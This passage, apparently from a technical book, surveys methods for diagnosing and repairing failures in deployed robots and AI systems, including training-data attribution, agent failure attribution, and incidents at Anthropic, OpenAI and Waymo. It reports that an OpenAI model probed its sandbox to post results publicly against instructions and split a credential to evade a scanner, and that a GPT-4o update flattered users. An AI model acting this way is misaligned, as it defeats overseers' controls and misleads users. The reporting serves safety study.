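When the cause of a failure is in the training data, engineers can look for the demonstrations responsible. The direct method is to leave out each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy and test it, but with 160 demonstrations this means training 160 policies. An influence function estimates the effect of each removal without retraining.

Agia's version, CUPID, deals with whole demonstrations and with the robot's success. Let *J* be the average result over many episodes, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. Suppose the developer gave demonstration ξ a little extra weight ε in training. The influence of the demonstration is the rate at which *J* would change:

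Ψ(ξ) = d*J*/dε at ε = 0, which equals −(∇*J*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ℓ(ξ) is the policy's average loss on the demonstration, and ∇ℓ(ξ) is the direction of change in θ that would increase that loss fastest. The matrix *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the current θ, and *H*⁻¹ converts this demonstration's gradient into the change in θ that retraining would produce. ∇*J* describes how that change would affect the robot's results. The formula has a minus sign because training reduces the loss.

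Nobody can calculate ∇*J* directly, since it depends on how the world responds to the robot. Agia therefore estimates the influence from test episodes:

Ψ(ξ) = the average over episodes τ of (*R*(τ)/*T*) · ΣΣ ψ(*a*′, *a*),

where *R*(τ) is +1 or −1, *T* is the number of steps, and ψ(*a*′, *a*) is how much extra weight on the demonstrated action *a* would raise the (log) probability of the robot's action *a*′, each in its own situation. The double sum covers every action in the episode and every action in the demonstration. A demonstration therefore gains credit for encouraging what the robot did in successful episodes and loses credit for encouraging what it did in failures. If these effects, divided by *T*, come to 0.2 in each of three successes and 0.6 in each of two failures, the score is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.6)/5 = −0.12, and removing the demonstration should help.

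In the recycling-bin task, every episode CUPID analysed was a failure, and it traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. A policy trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of episodes, up from zero. In another task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Most of the horizontal demonstrations happened to have a white background. Against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. Curating the data with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. A rival method, which learned to tell successful situations from failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The stacked book did trigger them, but removing demonstrations with stacked books would not have broken the link between white backgrounds and horizontal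 pulls.

Each test had only 25 episodes, but a rise from 11 successes to 21 is unlikely to be luck. Retraining also tests the diagnosis, because it changes the suspected cause and shows the effect. Data that CUPID had selected for small policies also improved π0, so at least some of the fault lay in the demonstrations rather than in one particular policy.

The method can't identify which demonstrations are missing from the data, although it can rank new ones once they are recorded. It also scores each demonstration separately and ignores interactions between them. If two demonstrations teach the same bad habit, removing only one may achieve little. In one of the simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so the data had no bad part to find. Scoring a whole data set takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is a small amount for 160 demonstrations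 but a large one for the data sets used to train the largest models.

### Robots that run their own tests

A robot that is still in the situation where it failed can act and observe the result, which isn't possible with a recording. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz used a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. They gave it a graph that links eight checks to 16 parts of the robot and ten possible problems. When a check fails, the program lists the problems that could explain it, then picks a test relevant to about half of them, so that either result eliminates many. If every test split the list evenly, four tests would be enough to identify one problem out of ten.

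In the first demonstration, something covered the depth camera on the robot's head, so its navigation program registered obstacles everywhere. The wheels were turning as commanded, but the robot made no progress. The robot held its gripper in front of the camera, which should have detected a marker there but didn't. Either the camera or the arm could have been at fault. The robot then held the gripper in front of its laser scanner, which registered the obstruction, so the arm was working. No available test could distinguish a broken camera from a covered one. The robot only had a remedy for a covered camera, so it swept its arm across its face, cleared the camera and drove on.

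Thierauf and Scheutz report three more demonstrations, including one with a damaged wheel drive and a failed camera at the same time. The robot handled both faults because separate checks covered driving and vision. The paper reports no success rates. The researchers built the graph largely by hand, assumed that faults are not intermittent, and had to supply the possible problems and remedies in advance. Their robot can work out that its camera is covered, but the graph does not represent a shortage of pick-and-place training demonstrations.

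Hossen and colleagues look for causes in a robot's settings, such as how much clearance it keeps from obstacles. A standard navigation program has more than 220 settings, and correlations among them can mislead. In one of the team's experiments, missions in which the route planner failed more often seemed more likely to succeed, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for the obstacles along the route.

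Their method, CARE, therefore learns a causal graph. They ran a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, on 400 missions with randomly chosen settings. The program then worked out which settings affect intermediate quantities such as distance travelled, and which of those affect energy use and mission success. It ranks each path through the graph by its average causal effect, based on differences of the form

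E[*V*₂ | do(*V*₁ = *y*)] − E[*V*₂ | do(*V*₁ = *x*)].

This is the change in the expected value of *V*₂ when someone sets *V*₁ to *y* instead of *x*. The word "do" means that someone sets *V*₁, rather than just observing missions in which it happened to be *y*. In 50 further trials for each group of settings, changing the top-ranked settings made energy use vary the most, both in simulation and on a real Husky robot.

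CARE reached 95% accuracy in identifying root causes and was 27% more accurate than a method based on correlations. Accuracy dropped by 8% when Hossen and colleagues reused the graph on a different robot, a Turtlebot 3. The 95% also counts settings that CARE correctly left out, which makes a high score easier to reach. If a robot had 30 settings and three of them caused a fault, a method that named none would be 90% accurate. Each fault in the tests had between two and four root causes, so looking for a single cause would have been a mistake even in a system of explicit settings. 400 missions can cover a few dozen settings, but not the billions of numbers in a learned policy.

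### Which agent, and which step

When several software agents work on a task together, the log may exceed a hundred steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can find the cause of a failure in such a log. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. They define the cause as the earliest decisive error, the first action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Steps before the corrected action stay the same but later ones may change, which avoids simple replay's flaw of holding them fixed.

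Applying this definition requires judging what would have happened. Three experts spent about 84 hours making these judgements from the logs, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

The language model GPT-4o then searched the log using three methods: reading it all at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The figures below are averages across automatically generated and hand-built systems, and across runs with and without the correct answer to the task.

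| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. But across all the failures of one hand-built system, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. That may be enough for a developer to decide which agent to improve first.

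Later benchmarks don't rely on experts' judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The cause is therefore known. However, inserted errors can leave traces that natural errors don't, and a high score on runs with such traces doesn't show that a model can work out causes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier given only one step of the agent's reasoning at a time identified it in 95% to 100% of runs by ALFAgent and another agent. In ALFAgent's runs, the reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

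Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may well do better, but part of the difficulty is that a failure can have more than one cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a run may contain several decisive errors, and that choosing the earliest is a convention. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that another collection, TRAIL, has 841 errors in 148 logs, or nearly six per log. If an agent misreads a date at step 5 and a second agent skips the check at step 20 that would have caught it, correcting either error might save the task. The developer may prefer to fix the check, since it would also catch other mistakes.

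### Three faults in the code around a model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the software that runs the models. A change in the model itself would have been a natural guess, since many AI products change when their developer retrains the model.

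The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This share is much higher than the share of requests because people send many messages. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each message had been routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too, while other users noticed nothing.

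The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model outputs. Anthropic dates that change to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The new code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

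This third fault is also a case of entanglement. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared, and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between calculations at different levels of precision, and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

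Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety evaluations and early trials of changes on small groups missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not spoil the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 0.8% of the answers come from the wrong server. If half of those eight answers are still correct, the score falls by at most 0.4 percentage points. For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point from one random set of questions to another. Anthropic plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, where the routing error occurred.

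Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

This was arguably ordinary debugging, since the engineers didn't need to understand what the model had learned, but the model made it harder. A conventional program that received a wrong value might have crashed or produced an obvious error, whereas Claude produced a fluent but somewhat worse answer. Because its answers vary anyway, the problem was harder to notice.

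*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reported on 12 September that engineers had found the root causes. However, they only suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4 and could never reproduce it there. They reversed the change for that model anyway, as a precaution.

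## Correcting a system that is already in use

The quickest corrections, like Anthropic's reversal of its change to Sonnet 4, often come before anyone has confirmed the cause. An operator can stop a robot in minutes, but stopping it doesn't improve its policy. Retraining can improve the policy, but it takes longer and may make the robot worse at tasks it used to handle.

Suppose 5% of a packing robot's orders contain glass jars, and the robot fails on 20% of those orders and on 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

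*F* = 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95%.

The operator can lower *F* by giving the robot fewer jars, which changes *p*(*s*), or by making it better at handling them, which changes *f*(*s*).

### Corrections that leave the policy unchanged

If people pack the jars instead, the robot's failure rate drops to 1% at once, but the defect is still there and the warehouse has to pay for the extra labour. Waymo similarly kept its cars off faster roads that might flood. Stopping a system also prevents failures that nobody has identified yet, but a sudden stop can be dangerous. A car might halt on a level crossing, or a household robot might freeze with a hot pan in its gripper.

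Returning to an earlier version fixes whatever the latest update broke. It doesn't help if the robot has always dropped jars, and it brings back every defect the update fixed. The old version may also no longer suit the rest of the system. Because of entanglement, a grip policy trained with a new vision model may work badly with the old one, so operators need saved copies of the whole system, not only of θ.

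A guard blocks some of the policy's actions, as Koopman's checker does. After the stove failure in *HomeLoop*, a developer could add a guard that blocks any command to switch off an appliance that a resident had switched on. The guard would work in every home immediately, provided the robot could tell who had switched the appliance on. But the policy would still choose the wrong action, and might repeat the blocked command forever instead of continuing its task. The guard would also stop the robot from switching off a stove the resident had forgotten about.

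If a system takes instructions in words, developers can change those instructions or the tools it can use. Anthropic did both in Project Vend. A new instruction can affect many more situations than a guard that blocks one action, so its side effects are harder to foresee. For example, a robot told "never interfere with the stove" might refuse to clean it.

### Repairing the program around a model

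Some robots run control programs written by a language model, which can also repair them. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes Python programs that call ready-made functions for vision, planning and movement. The system records the inputs and outputs of each call, with images from just before and after it. The agent reads this record, revises the program and runs it again, without any change to the language model's parameters.

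In one simulated household task, the robot couldn't reach a radio on a table. According to the record, the vision function had located the radio correctly, but the navigation function kept returning an error. The agent had chosen a stopping point within about 20 cm of the table's edge, which the collision-avoidance rules didn't allow. The agent added a routine for approaching from other sides, and the robot picked up the radio. ASPIRE stores such repairs as "skills", short notes that describe the symptom, the repair and when to use it. Before a skill enters the shared library, a second agent has to reproduce its success.

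Most tests took place in simulation, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model. On LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of altered tabletop tasks, average success rose from 14% to 62% when the agent had the detailed records and could test its repairs. It reached 72% when the agent also tried several programs in each round. In a task where one arm passes an object to another, ASPIRE succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% across 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks.

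Skills from simulation also helped a coding agent program a real two-armed robot. With the relevant skill, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without it, and worked a drawer in 11 of 20, compared with none. The agent also used roughly a tenth as many tokens on the can task and a quarter as many on the drawer.

In another experiment, a real robot learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Its first attempt ended after 51 minutes with the cube unsolved, but it solved the cube in the next two attempts. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3. A person still had to scramble the cube and reset the scene. Three attempts are too few to show how reliable the robot would be.

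The main limit of this approach is that the agent can only combine the functions it has. If the robot can't sense how hard it is gripping a jar, the agent may find a clumsy way around the problem, but it can't write a program that responds to grip force.

### Learning from people's interventions

Retraining changes the policy itself, and the data for it often comes from people who take over when a robot is about to fail. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) described an early system of this kind, called Sirius. A person watches a robot arm at work and steers it when necessary, as in HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger. While the arm keeps working, a computer trains the next version of the policy on the data collected so far.

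Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: the original demonstrations, the robot's ordinary actions, people's interventions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention. Those 15 actions took about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake. Training then maximises

E[*w*(*c*) · log π_θ(*a* | *o*)], with *w*(*c*) = *P*\*(*c*)/*P*(*c*),

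where *P*(*c*) is the share of the data in class *c* and *P*\*(*c*) is the share that the developers want it to have. They set *P*\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the actions just before them. The demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest.

Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 70% ordinary robot actions, 6% interventions and 4% actions just before interventions. Each intervention step then gets a weight of 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, each demonstration step gets 1, and each ordinary robot step gets 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The policy does not learn from the last 15 actions before an intervention.

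Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two real tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, the robot's unassisted success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than with the best earlier methods. The share of steps that needed a person also fell. In simulation, the team could discard most of the recordings without harming the policy if it started with those that had the fewest interventions. For one task, keeping 15% of the data worked at least as well as keeping all of it.

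The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 trials each. Each task had only one human operator, and a different operator might have intervened earlier or later. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its newer system, which detects failures automatically, reduced the rate of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve.

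### Better robots get different corrections

Sirius treats an intervention as a sign that the robot was failing, and ordinary unsupervised steps as acceptable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested assumptions of this kind with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm try to place coloured shapes in matching holes 64 times, and could push the arm towards the correct hole. Without intervention, the robot would succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

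On average, people failed to correct 11.3% of the weaker robot's 48 mistakes but only 2.8% of the better robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its mistakes. People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the better robot's 48 good trials, compared with 2.0% of the weaker robot's. They corrected the better robot earlier than the weaker one when the arm's movements were efficient or made its goal obvious. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

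This affects both the training data and the measurement of progress. People wait longer before correcting a robot that performs poorly, so going back 15 actions may not reach the start of its mistake. As the robot improves, they may begin correcting behaviour that they used to accept, in which case interventions will fall more slowly than failures. The study doesn't rule out the opposite effect over months of use. Its participants supervised a single session and had a good reason to keep paying attention, because they believed that their pay depended on the robot's success.

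### Learning from good and bad attempts

Human corrections are also a poor way to teach speed or smoothness. Researchers at Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the results of its own attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). They call the method Recap and the resulting policy π\*0.6.

A robot first attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If *V* is minus this estimate, the advantage of the next *N* steps is

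*A* = *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ) − *N*,

where *o*ₜ is the observation before those steps and *o*ₜ₊ₙ the observation after them. For example, the value function might estimate that 100 steps remain. If it estimates 85 after ten more steps, the advantage is −85 + 100 − 10 = 5, because the robot has saved five steps. If the robot drops a part and the estimate rises to 130, the advantage is −40.

The policy trains on all these actions, good and bad, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is in use, the developers always give the policy the label for a good action. Human corrections get this label automatically, which assumes that people correct the robot well. Sirius discards the actions that led to an intervention, whereas Recap keeps them as examples of poor actions.

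Amin and colleagues tested Recap on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Their baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of each task but not on its own attempts. Recap more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour. It also more than doubled the number of button-up shirts folded per hour, which was their measure for mixed laundry. Failure rates on these two tasks fell by about half. Success exceeded 90% on every main task except mixed laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours in a row. The company reported these results itself, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

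A single round of retraining didn't always help. The number of boxes the robot assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second. Each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human interventions. An operator who tested only the first new version might have given up on the method.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove one defect. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the old policy often folded it incorrectly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar was centred and facing upwards at the end. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that retraining can repair a known defect, although the shirt and its starting position were always the same.

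### Rebuilding a failure in simulation

Hundreds of real attempts may be too expensive or dangerous, especially if the robot breaks something whenever it fails. *F4R* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) therefore moves most of the practice into simulation. A vision-language model first analyzes videos of the failed episode to identify the earliest mistake and the conditions that led to it. The system then reconstructs the objects and their positions and generates many variations of those conditions. For instance, if a drawer at an unusual angle caused the failure, the system varies the angle.

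It also adapts earlier successful motions to these simulated scenes and trains the policy on the adapted motions and the original real demonstrations. It then trains the policy with reinforcement learning in the same scenes. Yu and colleagues applied this method to a version of π0.5 on four tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. The results below average 20 real trials per task under the original conditions and under conditions that had caused failures.

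| Training | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad variations (RLinf-Co) | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |
| F4R without the original real data | 85% | 86.25% |

Under the failure conditions, F4R succeeded in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 57 after the extra demonstrations. RLinf-Co scored lower than F4R with the same architecture and the same amount of simulated practice, but its variations were spread widely, which suggests that the diagnosis helped. In a separate test of 80 episodes, the diagnosis was right on the first attempt in 69 cases and within two attempts in 74. During deployment, somebody would have to know that the first diagnosis was wrong before asking for another.

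Yu and colleagues also ran three rounds of repair on two tasks. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. If each score came from 20 trials, as in the main tests, the last increase was one extra success. Success at picking up fruit reached 100% after one round and stayed there. In a further test with distracting objects on the table, the repaired robot still failed in 30% of fruit-picking trials.

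### Forgetting

Retraining can damage old skills because the same parameters θ control the robot's behaviour in every situation. If the new data contain only glass jars, training does not penalize changes that make the robot worse at handling books. Suppose retraining cuts the packing robot's failure rate on jars from 20% to 2% but raises its failure rate on everything else from 1% to 2%. The overall rate is now 2%, slightly worse than before, even though a test on jars alone would show a large improvement.

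The usual precaution against forgetting is to keep old data in the training set, as F4R does with its real demonstrations. Without them, the robot succeeded in seven fewer of its 80 trials under the original conditions and in three fewer under the failure conditions. One would expect this pattern from forgetting, but a difference of seven trials could be chance, and even without the demonstrations the policy did better in both conditions than before the repair.

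Amin and colleagues also start each round from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version, and train it on all the data for the task so far. They found this helped avoid drift, the gradual build-up of unwanted changes over successive rounds. However, they trained a separate model for each task in these experiments, so their results don't show whether learning to make espresso would make a robot worse at folding laundry.

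### An update that flattered its users

Retraining also goes wrong when the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety concern, including for people's mental health. On 28 April, it began returning users to an earlier version.

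OpenAI trains its models partly on user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation of why the model's answers were overly supportive but insincere. The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

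More ratings wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and 60% of people would give a thumbs-up to an honest answer and 75% to a flattering one. Training on these ratings will favour flattery, and increasing their number from a thousand to a million will only make that result more certain. People rate the answer when they read it, so the ratings don't measure whether they are glad of it after the business has failed.

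The withdrawal worked quickly because OpenAI still had an acceptable earlier version, but it didn't fix the process that had produced the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* therefore lists further measures, including more guardrails for honesty and changes to training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). OpenAI also admitted that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

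Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the first explanation thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. He also noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, so this failure came from a routine update process.

Robots can learn from flawed feedback too. Recap's reward subtracts one point for every step, which encourages speed. A robot that saves time by banging the cups together is not penalized for it unless the people judging its work count it as a failure.

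### Testing a change before everyone gets it

Before releasing a repair, developers can run regression tests, which repeat tasks the system used to handle and tasks that earlier updates were meant to fix. These tests can reveal forgetting, but only in the situations they include. If the system acts partly at random, developers also need to run each test several times. For example, if the system normally fails each of 200 tasks 2% of the time, a developer who runs each task once should expect about four failures even if nothing has become worse.

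In shadow running, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old version controls the robot. Engineers record and compare the actions each version chooses. This can reveal software crashes, slow responses and disagreements on current inputs without exposing the public to the new version's mistakes. For example, the recording will show if a robotaxi's new software would have stopped before a flooded road when the old software didn't.

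But shadow running, like replaying a recording, can't show what would have happened after the new version first acted differently from the one in use. For example, a shadow copy of a shopping agent can't be allowed to place an order, so it never receives the shop's reply. People also can't react to actions that never take effect, so the test can't show whether customers would learn to talk the new agent into discounts.

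A staged release can reveal these effects because it puts the new version into real use on a small part of the fleet. If a company has 10,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day, putting the update on 1% of them gives it 10,000 test runs a day. By the rule of three, a day without failures suggests a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A defect that appears once in 100,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of showing up that day, but it would cause about ten failures a day after the full release.

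The first group to receive an update also has to resemble the rest. Testing on robots in dry cities won't show how an update handles floods, and staff may use a product differently from the public. Some harms, such as people coming to depend on a chatbot's approval, take longer to appear than the trial lasts. But if the update repairs a dangerous defect, waiting leaves that defect in the rest of the fleet for longer.

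### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes serious problems that emerged when the company first gave some of its staff access to a model that had earlier disproved a conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. By monitoring this use, OpenAI observed behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

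In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model faster as part of a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

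In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model openly wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Guards that check one action at a time can fail in this way because a capable agent may find a series of permitted actions with the same forbidden result.

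OpenAI paused access to the system and turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

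This is a good example of the full cycle of debugging, but the evidence that it worked is limited. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and it notes that the model might not attempt the same action again because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a shared computing system. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the low severity was partly luck. Other incidents later led OpenAI to pause some training in August and September 2026.

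### Do patches add up to a better system?

One objection to debugging deployed systems is that developers accumulate patches without improving the underlying policy. In Koopman's heavy-tail example, repairing 950 kinds of event out of 10,000 barely reduced the failure rate. Rules added as guards can also conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and somebody has to check that no pair gives the robot contradictory orders, such as "stop for water" and "never stop on a bridge".

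ASPIRE gives some support to the objection. Its verifier checks each skill only once, when the skill enters the library. Lu and colleagues warn that skills may later become outdated or misleading and can hurt performance on individual tasks. In some tests, replacing the language model also helped more than adding skills. On one group of LIBERO-Pro tasks, starting with an empty skill library, Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 56% and Claude Opus 5.5 had a success rate of 99%.

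On the other hand, the library did improve results on new tasks. With skills from 90 earlier tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31% of trials on longer tasks it hadn't practised, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents, and its success rate rose as the library grew. In a later test, the agent used the full library to revise its programs for five tasks with low scores. On one of them, it went from 0 to 36 successes in 50 trials, but it also had more time for debugging, so the library may not explain the whole improvement.

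The objection is much weaker against retraining. Recap and F4R changed the policies themselves, and F4R's repaired policy worked on variations of a failure, not just one exact scene. But neither result answers the heavy-tail argument, because neither shows that the robots got better at handling kinds of failure that nobody had seen yet.

A patch can be useful even if it never improves the policy. A guard protects people while the slower repair is under way. Developers can also check whether the policy is improving by counting how often the guard intervenes. If a guard against crushing jars blocks 40 actions in every 10,000 orders before retraining and four afterwards, and the orders contain the same share of jars, the policy has probably improved. If it still blocks 40, the policy has probably not improved, and the guard is still preventing the damage.

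## Checking whether a repair worked, and whether defects run out

Counting failures before and after a repair works well when failures are frequent, as with a robot that used to crush ten jars a day. Serious failures are usually much rarer. While engineers wait for enough of them to count, the fleet grows, the seasons change and new software arrives, all of which can also change the number of failures. Waymo had these difficulties with two defects in its robotaxis, which drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

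### A courtesy feature and a school bus

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses, so a car that is in a bus's way moves on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), earlier versions of the software already had this feature. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

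This was a regression, and also a case of entanglement, because Waymo had changed the predictions and the harm came through the courtesy feature. Testing the two parts separately might well have missed it. To catch it, a test of the whole car would have needed a stopped school bus and a wait long enough for the courtesy feature to act.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo learned of it through its own monitoring. A news report from Atlanta described an event on the same date, in which a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that this report led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA thought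 other such incidents were very likely to have occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, and in October they found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo updated its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last car received the fix eight weeks after the first known event. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the defect, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

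### Buses passed after the update

In a letter described by The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one incident, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had developed a fix and whether it would stop driving when children were travelling, as the district had requested.

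The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had issued 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo attributed only 12 to the defect, so at least eight of Austin's 20 must have had another explanation, or one Waymo had not yet found.

An incident in Austin illustrates another possible explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating it, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop, but three others then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"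 A fourth vehicle passed while the car waited for a reply. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, followed by the vehicle behind it.

The recall remedy, the November update, stops the software from giving priority to keeping out of the bus's way. According to the NTSB, that priority played no part in this incident, because the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. The update could therefore have worked as intended and still not have prevented the incident.

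Suppose that 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses used to produce ten violations, six because of the courtesy feature, two because of wrong remote advice and two because the car failed to notice the stop arm. A perfect repair of the courtesy feature leaves four. The engineers who made the repair would test for that defect, find it gone and correctly consider the repair a success. The school district counts violations from every cause, so it would also be right to say that cars still pass its buses illegally.

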